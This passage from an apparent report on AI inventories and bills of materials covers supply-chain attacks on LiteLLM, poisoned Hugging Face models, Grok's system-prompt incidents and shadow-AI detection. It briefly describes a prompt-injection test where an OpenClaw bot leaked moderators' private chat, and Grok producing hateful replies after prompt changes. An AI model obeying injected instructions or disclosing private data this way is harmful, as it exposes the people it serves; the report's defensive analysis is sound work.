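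The G7 agencies took on that second job and published the general concept on 12 June 2025, according to *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI. German and Italian officials then led the work on the details, which lasted until February 2026. The French agency ANSSI's announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), describes the result as guidance on what people can reasonably expect from such a list. The guidance is voluntary and adds to the general SBOM elements rather than replacing them, so an AIBOM still has to cover the ordinary software.

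### Fifty elements in seven clusters

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorts its 50 elements into seven clusters. Many of the elements serve buyers or auditors, and an incident responder short on time would use perhaps a third of them.

| Cluster | Elements | What a responder would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | When the author last updated the AIBOM; which components contain or derive from which |
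| System level properties | 9 | The system's components, version and last update; the outside services it exchanges data with |
| Models | 13 | Identifier, version, producer, hash and lineage |
| Datasets | 10 | Identifier, hash, provenance, and whether the data is sensitive |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Libraries and frameworks the system needs to run |
| Security properties | 4 | Where to find known vulnerabilities; whom to contact about a new one |
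| Key performance indicators | 2 | Usual uptime, speed and volume of requests |

The most useful element is probably the dependency relationship, in the metadata cluster. It can record that one component includes another, as in an ordinary SBOM, or that one is largely derived from another. Responders can follow these derivation links from a faulty model to its fine-tunes.

The generation context records whether the author made the AIBOM before, during or after the build, the step that turns source code into a runnable program. An AIBOM made from source code may list only the versions that the engineers requested, while one made after the build can list the versions that were actually included.

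Two facts that matter in an incident have no dedicated element. The first is a model's lineage, meaning the models it came from. It shares an element with the model's capabilities and limitations, although an author can also record it as a derivation link. The second is which models a developer trained on each dataset. An author can explain this in the dataset's description, but a program can't reliably search descriptions that everyone words differently.

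The G7 list also has no element for which employee is responsible for a system or how to switch it off. The insurer would still need its model inventory to record this information.

### An AIBOM for the claims assistant

A real AIBOM is a long file that people rarely read from top to bottom. A much shortened one for the invented insurer's claims assistant might contain this:

```
AIBOM updated 24 March 2026, 11:05 UTC

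claims assistant 31
    includes litellm 1.82.7 (pkg:pypi/litellm)
    includes hosted language model 5      hash: unknown
    includes home-claims classifier 4     hash: 7c1e...
    includes policy document store        hash: b09a...
    exchanges data with the hosted model's supplier

home-claims classifier 4
    derived from open-weight model 2      hash: 52fd...
    trained on past home claims           hash: e83b...

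open-weight model 2
    trained on forum comments 3           hash: unknown
```

LiteLLM is an open-source program that gives developers access to hundreds of language models, and the insurer uses it to exchange text with the hosted model. The code in brackets is a package URL, a standard identifier that also records where the package comes from.

The AIBOM lists the hosted model's hash as "unknown", following the G7 guidance for cases where the author cannot access the file, so it would not show if the supplier changed the model without notice. The insurer can hash its document store, but a single hash for the whole store would not have identified the outdated policy that led to the wrong answers about burst pipes.

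The G7 list has no element for prompts, including system prompts, though an author could enter one under "other software tools and components".

The AIBOM also leaves out how much the assistant can do without a person's approval. The G7 group recognized that an element for autonomy could help people judge how much damage a compromise might do, but left it out because countries may deal with autonomy differently, for example through safety rules. A responder who finds a compromised package in two systems therefore can't tell from their AIBOMs that one only drafts letters and the other can pay claims.

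### Which systems use a compromised package?

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python packages. These versions stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, explains in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the code could also spread across machines managed with Kubernetes.

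A public database of vulnerabilities has an entry on the attack that programs can read directly. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) gives the package as `pkg:pypi/litellm` and the affected versions as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The insurer could use it as follows:

1. Search every AIBOM for a component with that identifier.
2. Keep the components whose version is 1.82.7 or 1.82.8.
3. Follow the inclusion links up to the systems that contain them.

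| System | AIBOM for 24 March | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims assistant | LiteLLM 1.82.7 | Affected |
| Renewals letter writer | LiteLLM 1.82.6 | Not affected |
| Call-centre search | None | Unknown |

The search itself takes seconds. Most of the responder's time would go on the call-centre search, because a missing AIBOM proves nothing either way.

The responder also has to search the AIBOMs from the right day. If the engineers rebuild the claims assistant that evening with a safe version of LiteLLM, its newest AIBOM will list only the safe version, even though the thieves already have the insurer's keys. A search on Wednesday therefore requires Tuesday morning's AIBOM, so the insurer has to keep old ones. The insurer then has to cancel the stolen keys. An AIBOM doesn't list keys, but the outside services it lists are a good place to start.

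Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert for Britain's health service, reports that PyPI did not quarantine the versions until 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. Responders should assume the longer period, because under the shorter estimate nobody would check a developer's laptop that installed LiteLLM at noon, and that laptop probably has no AIBOM.

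LiteLLM's developers believe the attack came through Trivy, a security scanner they ran while preparing releases. Even a complete SBOM for LiteLLM would probably have omitted Trivy, because the scanner is not part of the product.

Users who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs, were safe because its makers had pinned the dependencies, fixing the exact version of each. For everyone else, LiteLLM offered scripts that volunteers had written to find the bad versions, and FutureSearch put a checker online. Defenders had improvised similarly during Log4Shell. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) reports that neither its team nor an outside firm found signs of tampering in the last 20 versions. By 27 March, LiteLLM had published hashes of the releases it had checked so that users could verify their own copies.

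Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) reports that version 1.107.0 ran credential-stealing code whenever Python started. The attackers used a leaked master key that nobody had revoked, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). They used it to steal access tokens for GitHub, the site where developers store and release code, and took over LiteLLM's release process. Docker users had been safe from the earlier attack, but Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, describes malicious packages on both PyPI and Docker this time.

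An insurer with AIBOMs could have repeated its March search with a new version number. If it had decided in March to rely on the Docker image, it would have had to reconsider that decision.

### Which models descend from a faulty dataset?

Suppose version 3 of the forum comments turns out to have the labelling errors that were so slow to trace through model cards. With AIBOMs, the insurer can search for every model that has the dataset somewhere in its ancestry:

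1. Find the dataset by its identifier or hash, along with any datasets derived from it.
2. List the models that a developer trained on any of these.
3. Add the models derived from those models, then the models derived from the new ones, and continue until a pass adds nothing.

The search finds the open-weight model, then the home-claims classifier, then, through an inclusion link, the claims assistant. It also finds any motor-claims classifier the insurer has built on the same open-weight model. The result is a list of models to test, because, as with LAION-5B, descent from a faulty dataset does not prove that a model behaves badly.

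The search works only if every link is recorded, and the insurer can record only the links it knows about. It has to find out from the open-weight model's publisher that the model was trained on the forum comments, and many publishers do not supply such facts. On Hugging Face, the field for a model's parent is optional and nobody verifies it, according to *modelDNA* (2026), which cites an earlier study in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. Some of those models are originals with no parent, but Erfan and colleagues found that datasets are also poorly recorded.

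Some missing parent models may be recoverable. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) searched models' settings files as well as their model cards and found a possible parent for 93% of the models in its own collection. The possible parents were unchecked strings of text, so the share of models with a correct parent is probably lower.

Another method compares the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model still resembles its parent. *modelDNA* counts at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 that found traces of ancestry after fine-tuning, merging or compression. Its method was designed more to avoid wrongly accusing a developer of copying than to avoid missing a relationship. An incident responder would have the opposite priority, because testing an unrelated model takes an afternoon,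 while missing a related one leaves the fault in use. Comparing weights can connect the insurer's classifier to the open-weight model, but it does not reveal which dataset the publisher used.

### Names, hashes and signatures

Friedman and Leiserson warn against identifying a model by name alone, as people usually do. Names are not always unique, and different organizations may shorten or reuse them. On Hugging Face, a model's full name begins with the publisher's account name. If a publisher gave up its account and a stranger could register that name, an old reference could lead to the stranger's files.

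The files under a model's name can also change without the account changing hands. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that security researchers at malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. Two had a program for remotely controlling Windows computers hidden at the end of the model file. On 26 November, an update made both models begin every reply with a command that unpacked and ran the program.

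Someone who downloaded one of these models on 25 November got the hidden program without the command that started it, while someone who downloaded it two days later got both. An AIBOM that listed only the model's name would be the same for both users, but one that included a hash of the file would differ.

A hash is less helpful if an attacker who replaces a file can also replace the hash listed beside it. A digital signature makes this harder because the publisher computes it from the file using a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone changes even one character of the file, the check fails. The G7 guidance asks the author to sign the AIBOM. Since the AIBOM contains each model's hash, one signature can protect both the list and the models.

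A valid signature shows who signed a file and that it has not changed since, but not that the file is safe or that an AIBOM is accurate. The owner of the malicious Hugging Face account could have signed both versions of each model. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the intruders controlled the release process, so any signature it added automatically would also have been valid.

Some researchers have tried to make the contents of an AIBOM harder to falsify. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which records the datasets, software and hashes while a developer trains a model, then signs the result. Another tool, Atlas, runs the work inside protected hardware and logs each step. The insurer could use such a tool the next time it retrained its classifier, but not for the underlying open-weight model, which somebody else had already trained.

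### How complete and accurate generated AIBOMs are

Few people write an AIBOM by hand. The OWASP generator that Erfan and colleagues used takes the name of a model on Hugging Face, collects the public information about it and puts it in a CycloneDX file. It then scores the file out of 100, multiplying the share of fields present in each of five categories by that category's weight.

| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present |
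|---|---|---|
| Required structure | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, such as the model's purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% |
| Identity and licence | 20 | 82% |
| Model card details | 30 | 20% |
| Links to code, papers and files | 10 | 68% |

These averages total 57 points, and penalties for missing important fields reduce the mean score to 54.3. No model scored more than 68.7. The mean is inflated because the first 20 points are for items the generator can supply by itself, such as the name of the file format and a serial number.

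The generator may have caused some of the gaps. It recorded no intended use for any model, although model cards have a standard section for it and a person reading the cards would surely have found some. Models with both a linked research paper and a named dataset had better records in other respects. About half of them listed technical limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a trial at a large multinational software company in 2024. Automatic lookup filled 40% of the fields for other companies' models. Employees would have had to fill in the rest themselves or leave them blank.

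Researchers have done less to measure whether the entries are correct. *AIGen* (2026) presents a generator that records training runs as they happen and uses a small language model to write the descriptions. Its developers tested it on eight open-source projects, which produced 124 fields. They rated 59% of the fields as free of errors, 32% as good with minor omissions, and the other 9%, or about 11 fields, as having substantial gaps or errors. The test was small, and the developers graded their own tool. A wrong entry can do more harm than a blank one during an incident, because a blank prompts the responder to ask someone for the missing information.

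Generators disagree even for ordinary software. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) compared tools from GitHub and Microsoft on the same projects. For projects in the Go programming language, the tools agreed on 76.8% of components, but on only 32.6% when the version also had to match. That is a serious weakness for a search like the one for LiteLLM, which had to distinguish the safe version 1.82.6 from the unsafe 1.82.7.

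### What suppliers withhold and what buyers could demand

Better generators can't recover information that a supplier withholds. Many of the largest developers treat their training data and their models' lineage as trade secrets, according to Friedman and Leiserson, so this information is often missing for the most widely used models. Suppliers may also fear that listing their datasets would invite lawsuits, a risk that the designers of datasheets had already encountered.

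The US Commerce Department proposed a similar requirement for internet-connected cars, under which importers and manufacturers would file an SBOM or a list of hardware components every year. Companies objected that the information was sensitive, and the department dropped the requirement from its 2025 final rule (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). Companies now certify that they have checked their supply chains, and they keep the evidence in case the department asks for it.

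Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields that suppliers dislike and have suppliers openly mark what they leave out. An insurer choosing between two hosted models could then at least compare how much each supplier was withholding. CISA's guidance for ordinary SBOMs similarly allows buyers to treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential details.

Friedman and Leiserson also object to the G7 list. They argue that elements described as "not mandatory" can't serve as a minimum, that some are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently, and that the agencies did not base the list on input from the wider community. The first objection is weak, since CISA's own minimum elements for SBOMs create no legal requirements either. The second is stronger, because one supplier could answer the element for security controls with a sentence and another with a link to a 60-page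 manual, and software could not compare the two answers. Friedman and Leiserson's own starting list has 21 fields, mostly names, versions, sources, licences and hashes. But it also includes data origin and processing history, which they admit are hard to record consistently.

They propose that buyers start by asking for less than a full AIBOM. A contract would require the supplier to keep an inventory of its components, including models and datasets, that is good enough to assess a new risk quickly. Customers could then ask whether a particular component was present. The supplier would not have to show anyone its inventory, so customers would have to trust its word, backed by contract law and penalties for false claims. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of the outside components in their custom software.

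The model legislation would require full AIBOMs only after about two years. Officials would have 540 days to settle the minimum contents and another 180 to write them into government contracts. The rationale for settling the contents first is that an early mandate would produce incompatible lists and make suppliers collect data of little use. During those two years, however, suppliers could release models without keeping the records that a later AIBOM would need.

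Governments differ in how much they require of suppliers. Since 2023, American law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to submit an SBOM when they seek approval, and the regulator may refuse an application if the SBOM is deficient. The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to document much of what the G7 list covers, though it does not specifically require an AIBOM. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew its instruction that federal agencies obtain standard security attestations from software suppliers, and left each agency to judge the risks for itself.

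Morgan Lewis suggests that buyers in higher-risk cases consider contracts that require an updated AIBOM whenever a model, dataset or component changes. A large customer might get this term from the developer of a hosted model, but a medium-sized insurer probably would not. The insurer has a better chance of getting the right to ask questions, because a developer can say whether its service runs LiteLLM 1.82.7 without disclosing its training data. The contract should set a deadline for answers, perhaps 24 hours. Without one, the insurer would be pressing its suppliers for answers one at a time, as companies did during Log4Shell.

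## Listing prompts, fine-tunes and agents, 2023 to 2026

The G7's list has no element for a system prompt, but changing a few sentences in a prompt can alter what a chatbot tells everyone who uses it. xAI said changed instructions had this effect on its chatbot, Grok, in May and July 2025. An inventory that listed only xAI's models would not have recorded either change.

### Grok in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, a version of Grok that replies publicly to posts on the social network X began answering unrelated questions with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. A user who asked about a picture of a dog got a long reply about killings of white farmers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

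VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints xAI's statement that someone made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it bypassed xAI's existing review process for prompt changes.

xAI did not name the person or say when it reversed the change. The false replies continued for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, and seemed to have stopped by Thursday. xAI published its explanation that night, nearly two days after the change (Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized*). It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the replies around the clock.

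xAI had already had a similar problem in February, when Grok's prompt shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump from being called leading sources of misinformation. An xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, in a post quoted by Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*.

### Grok in July 2025

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line that day, according to *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (NPR, 2025).

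Four days later xAI blamed different instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its statement. xAI said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a change to code that fed into the bot had unexpectedly brought back old instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post and to reply "just like a human". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread when it should have refused.

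The old instructions were live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. KEYT reported that xAI then stopped the public replies, though people could still use the private chat. xAI staff had noticed the problem that morning and found the lines responsible through experiments, including ablations (removing parts of a system to see what changes).

In the meantime, the public heard other explanations. CBS News quotes an initial statement about improving the model's training and a post from the next day in which Musk called Grok "too compliant to user prompts".

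### What versions and review could have done

Software engineers normally keep code in a version control system, which records who made each change, when they made it and which lines they changed. Prompts are text, so engineers can keep them there too and require a second person to approve each change before it goes live.

In May, such a record would have shown the new lines, when they were added and which account added them, and a responder could have restored the previous version within minutes. Required review could have prevented the incident, but only if nobody could bypass it. xAI had a review rule, but evidently someone could still change the running prompt directly. A stronger control would have the live service reject any prompt without a recorded approval. A short test would probably also have caught the change, since Grok was bringing up South Africa in replies about dogs and baseball.

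Reviewing the prompt file would have helped less in July, because other code had added the old instructions. Willison searched the history of Grok's published prompts for the line about political correctness and did not find it. xAI was updating the published prompts by hand, and Willison recommended updating them automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

The useful record is the complete text the model receives after the software has assembled it from all its sources. If xAI had compared a hash of the fixed instructions with that of the approved version, the two would have stopped matching at 11 p.m., hours before staff noticed anything. Comparing the old and new text would then have shown every added line. The engineers might still have needed experiments to learn which lines did the damage, but they could have removed all of them first. A change elsewhere had reactivated instructions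 that nobody meant to use again, as happened with the Power Peg code at Knight Capital.

*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025) asked what checks xAI had put in place since May.

A complete prompt history does not always explain a change in a model's behaviour. The Decoder reported that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. xAI may have adjusted the model itself, so a responder would also need to know the model's version.

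### What to record about each part

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends inventories of datasets, models, prompts and dependencies. The entries for the invented insurer's claims assistant might look like this on Monday 9 November 2026, the day the assistant starts telling customers that burst pipes are not covered.

| Part | What to record | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Supplier, exact version, settings, retirement date | Supplier's "latest" model; no exact version |
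| System prompt | Version, hash, author, approver, date | Prompt 14; product manager; approved by the risk analyst on 12 October |
| Fine-tune | Parent, training data, training settings, test results | Classifier 5; from open-weight model 2 and past home claims |
| Document store | Each document's hash, source and dates; search settings | 412 documents; last addition 1 November |
| Tools | What the system can do, and within what limits | Look up a policy; open a claim |
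| Accounts and keys | Permissions, owner, how to cancel | Three, listed below |

The first row contains a mistake. Suppliers often offer a hosted model under two kinds of name: one with a date or number that stays with a single version, and one, which may end in "latest", that points to whichever version the supplier currently prefers. If the supplier moves the second kind of name to a new version, the insurer's replies can change even though the insurer has changed nothing.

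Pinning the exact version would let the insurer test a new version and choose when to switch to it. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, so pinning only postpones the switch, and the entry should include the retirement date.

Each fine-tune needs its own entry, as SR 11-7 required for model variants. Many fine-tunes consist of an adapter, a small file of adjustments that works only with the model it was trained on, so the entry has to identify both the adapter and the model by hash. If engineers also record the training program and its settings, they can repeat the training without a dataset they find to be faulty.

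The insurer needs a hash for every document in the document store and the dates when each policy applies. A program could then find expired policies before a customer gets a wrong answer. The insurer should also record which model computes the embeddings used to search the store. If that model changes, the same question can bring up different passages even if the documents haven't changed.

### Agents' accounts and keys

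A chatbot that can only write text does harm through what people believe. An agent can also act, and its accounts and keys determine how far. Saul divides these machine identities into six kinds:

- service accounts, which programs use to log in
- API keys, which give access to an outside service
- OAuth tokens, which let one program act in another on someone's behalf
- trust between agents, where one accepts another's requests
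- credentials for the software that builds and releases the system
- secrets held by the software that coordinates its parts

Saul recommends recording the business function each one supports, its permissions, its normal behaviour, its human owner and a tested cancellation procedure.

| Account or key | What it allows | Owner | What stops if someone cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted-model key | Sending text to the supplier | Lead engineer | Coverage answers and renewals letters |
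| Claims-database account | Reading policies, opening claims | Head of claims | Claims through the assistant |
| Payment account | Payments up to $5,000 | Finance manager | Quick payments; staff pay by hand |

The first row shows that the renewals department uses the same key. If a thief steals it from the claims assistant, the insurer has to interrupt both systems, and the supplier's records may not show which one the thief came through. Separate keys would avoid both problems. The inventory should contain a label for each key and never the key itself, because otherwise anyone who can read the inventory can use the keys.

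Naming an owner also makes it more likely that someone will cancel a key promptly after a theft like the one through LiteLLM in March 2026.

### From one reply to one configuration

The insurer now has entries for the parts, but the responder also needs to know which versions were running together when a customer got a wrong answer. A model registry provides some of this information. This database holds every version of a model with its hash, parent, training run and test results, and marks the version in use. The deployment software reads the mark and loads that version. An engineer can roll back by moving the mark to an earlier version.

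Registries are designed mainly for models, so the insurer has to connect the other parts itself, for example by giving each combination a release number. Release 38 of the claims assistant might consist of prompt 14, classifier 5, the document store as of 1 November, and a particular set of tools and accounts. The engineers create a new release whenever any of these changes.

Each reply then needs a log entry. The Coalition for Secure AI's suggested fields include the time, the user, the text sent and received, the model's version, the retrieved documents, any tools an agent used, and an identifier that links one request's records across services. The insurer can add the release number. If the supplier reports a model version with the reply, the insurer should log that version, because the name it requested may only be "latest".

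On Monday morning the responder compares a wrong answer with a correct answer to the same question from the previous week.

| | Thursday 5 November | Monday 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 38 | 38 |
| Model version reported by supplier | 12 August | 6 November |
| System prompt | 14 | 14 |
| Documents retrieved | Current policy, expired policy | Current policy, expired policy |
| Answer on burst pipes | Covered | Not covered |

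The supplier changed the model on Friday, and the software has been retrieving an expired policy all along. The responder can ask an engineer to pin the August version and remove the policy without first proving how the two interacted. Comparing several pairs of replies would be wise, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The coalition also advises keeping the actual replies, because the model may not produce them again.

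If the supplier alters a model without changing the version it reports, the two columns will look identical. The insurer could ask the assistant 50 standard questions every morning and compare the answers with the previous day's. This might reveal that the model had changed, but not what the supplier had altered. The logs also contain whatever customers type about their homes and losses, so the insurer has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

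### The US government's inventories

The best public evidence on the accuracy of large AI inventories comes from the US government. A December 2020 executive order required federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress made this law two years later. Each entry describes a use case, meaning AI applied to a particular job, and may cover several models.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 20 agencies' lists of their AI uses. The lists contained about 1,200 current and planned uses. Five agencies had given full information about every use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. Two agencies had listed things that they later decided were not AI.

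GAO then examined one agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active uses in June 2025, up from the 10 the agency reported in August 2022. GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. Nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development, which would matter more in an emergency because a responder might not know whether there was a running system to shut off.

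Some entries were added very late. The IRS began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats in November 2022 but didn't list it until June 2025. Another entry combined three uses of one tool, which selected tax returns for audit in a research programme and in two other business units. The IRS argued that the uses belonged together because they had a similar goal. GAO's case for separate entries is stronger, at least for incidents, because a fault might affect only one use, and shutting down the tool would interrupt all three.

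The inventory also left out AI supplied by contractors. It omitted tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online and the AI that the company ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials responsible for the ID.me contract told GAO they had not known the company was using AI.

The IRS started checking entries for quality in 2024 but suspended the checks in early 2025 after losing staff. Officials then accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because they preferred a partial entry to none. This was reasonable under the circumstances, since even a partial entry gives a responder someone to contact.

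Other agencies did worse. GAO (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026. Its officials could not determine why there had been no earlier ones, citing missing documentation and staff turnover.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published the latest government-wide count on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 AI uses for 2025, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The growth rate is uncertain because counts for 2024 differ. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase from 1,757 uses, apparently an early tally for 2024. OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) had reached 2,133 by late January 2025, which makes the increase 69%.

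Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA's listed uses rose from 18 to 425, accounting for more than a quarter of the total increase, mainly because it began listing research projects. A spokeswoman said NASA's actual use of AI had not changed much, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Some agencies also don't keep the required identifier for each use, so nobody can reliably track an entry from year to year if its name changes.

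Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed "high-impact" uses lacked some of the required information on how the agency controls their risks. High-impact uses are those that form the main basis for important decisions.

OMB no longer expects agencies to file a separate entry for every use of an ordinary commercial product. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls separate entries "impracticable" and lets agencies combine them. That is sensible for a spelling checker, but an incident responder may need to know which offices use a particular chatbot.

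Agencies publish these inventories once a year, largely for public accountability, and leave out sensitive uses. The IRS's internal list is therefore a fairer test of whether an inventory can help in an emergency, but it had many of the same faults.

### Keeping the list current

Critics can reasonably argue that inventories go out of date almost at once. The insurer's claims assistant went from release 31 in March to release 38 in November, so a list that staff updated every January would have been wrong for most of the year.

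The usual reply is to generate the inventory from the systems that deploy the software. Deployment software must identify which prompt, model file and accounts to load, so it can record them in the inventory at each release. For these fields, this is clearly better than asking people to fill in a form. It would also have prevented the mismatch between the prompts xAI published and the ones it ran.

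Deployment software records only the changes made through it. If someone changes a live prompt directly, as happened at xAI in May, the generated list will miss the change. To catch such changes, the insurer would need a second program that regularly compares what is running with the registry.

Software also can't work out why a system exists, who should be responsible for it, or how much disruption turning it off would cause, so people have to supply those facts.

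GAO suggests requiring the key fields when someone first submits an entry, but IRS officials were right that strict forms may discourage people from reporting a system at all. The insurer could accept a partial entry for a planned system but have the deployment software block the system's release until the entry lists an owner and a fallback. It could also flag any entry whose owner has left the company. In 2025, staff departures made it harder for the IRS to tell which projects were still active.

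None of this would have found the AI at ID.me, because the IRS had bought an identity-checking service rather than deploying the AI itself. In May 2025 the agency still had not checked thousands of contract documents for AI.

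## Finding unrecorded AI use, 2023 to 2026

To find unreported AI, like the AI the IRS missed at ID.me, an organization has to ask its staff and look for traces of AI in records it keeps for other purposes.

### From chatbots to agents

The best-known early case was at Samsung, whose semiconductor business began letting engineers use ChatGPT in March 2023. Within about three weeks, according to Korean press reports, staff had pasted confidential source code into it and used it to write up an internal meeting. In early May Samsung banned such tools on company devices, partly because it could not easily retrieve or delete text held on another company's computers.

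Samsung had allowed the tool, so the March leaks were not strictly shadow AI. But for a while they led companies to picture the problem as an employee opening a chatbot's website and pasting in something confidential. A security team could look for that with a short list of web addresses.

Since then, suppliers have added AI to software that companies had already approved. Suppose the supplier of the invented insurer's video-meeting software switches on automatic summaries. The insurer's inventory lists the software, but not as AI. Nobody has bought or installed anything, and staff may not think of the summaries as AI. To catch such changes, someone has to read suppliers' release notes and check the administrator's settings, or get a contract that requires suppliers to give notice of them.

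Employees still use outside AI tools without permission. On 5 May 2026, Community Bank in Pennsylvania learned that someone had put customer information into an unauthorized AI application, according to a filing by its parent company, CB Financial Services (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) presumes it was an employee. The information included names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. Within two days, CB Financial Services had judged the incident serious enough to matter to investors. The bank's systems kept working, so an outage alarm would not have detected the incident.

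The newest kind of shadow AI is an agent that staff install themselves. OpenClaw, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is a free AI agent that runs on the user's computer and sends text to a language model. It can write emails, control a web browser and run commands. By early February 2026 it had more than 150,000 stars on GitHub, though stars measure interest, not installations. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* (2026) warns that users often give it wide access to their files and sometimes full control of the machine.

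That access makes an agent more dangerous than a chatbot, because the agent can disclose anything its user's computer can reach, not just what the user pastes in. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, a technique known as prompt injection. CrowdStrike, a security company, tried this on an OpenClaw bot that answered newcomers' questions on a chat server. In the public channel, it asked the bot to repeat the latest message from the other channels as a "memory test". The bot posted the moderators' private conversation where everyone could read it.

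### Web logs, account permissions and expenses

Most searches can start with records the company already has. Before a computer opens a website, it requests the site's numerical address from a domain-name server. The company can log these requests and compare them with a list of AI services. For example, CrowdStrike finds some copies of OpenClaw through requests for openclaw.ai. Such logs cover every computer on the network, including those where people only use a chatbot in the browser.

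Checking network logs against a list of AI services misses AI use on phones connected to mobile networks and any service too new to be on the list. It also misses AI features inside approved software, because the computer contacts the same site as before. A match alone does not prove much, since the employee may have read one page and left.

A second source is the list of outside apps that staff have allowed into their work accounts. When an employee clicks "allow" so that a scheduling assistant can read a work calendar, the calendar's supplier records the app, the employee and the permissions, and an administrator can usually see all of these in one place. The list includes tools that staff use from home. It is also the only one of these sources where an administrator can often cancel an app's access on the same page.

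The list omits tools that are not connected to a work account, such as a chatbot that an employee pastes text into or an agent that works through a browser where the employee has already logged in.

Expense claims and purchase records show who pays for AI subscriptions. Unlike web logs, they often include the name of a manager who knows what the tool is for. They miss free tools, subscriptions that employees pay for themselves, and AI included at no extra charge in products the company already buys. Service contracts need to be read separately, as the IRS found with ID.me, because the invoice may list identity checks but not AI.

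ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) recommends most of these checks, along with browser records, rather than another memo on acceptable use, because a memo does not reveal that an analyst is pasting customer records into a chatbot.

### One supplier, two programs

Suppose the insurer lets its programmers use a coding assistant that sends text to the same supplier as the claims assistant. One programmer has also installed OpenClaw and connected it to that supplier with a personal key. The insurer's records of the two programs might look like this:

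| | Approved coding assistant | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Network log** | | |
| Computer | Laptop 212 | Laptop 212 |
| Site contacted | The model's supplier | The model's supplier |
| Text sent | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| **Scan of the laptop** | | |
| Program running | Coding assistant | OpenClaw |
| Folder in the user's files | None of OpenClaw's | `.openclaw` |

The first three rows are identical, so the network log alone isn't enough to tell the two programs apart. The amount and timing of the traffic might help, but a heavily used coding assistant also sends a lot of text at odd hours. Siposova and Suisa (2026) point out in *OpenClaw and the Agentic Future* that a connection to WhatsApp's website could likewise come from an agent or from someone chatting in a browser. They work for Lasso, which sells AI security software, but their argument does not depend on its product.

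The insurer could make its network logs more informative by sending all approved traffic through one gateway, as it already does for the claims assistant with LiteLLM. A laptop that contacted the supplier directly would then stand out in the logs. This works only if every approved tool can use the gateway. The logs would still miss the use of an open-weight model that runs entirely on the laptop, because it needs no network connection after the initial download.

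### Scanning computers and code

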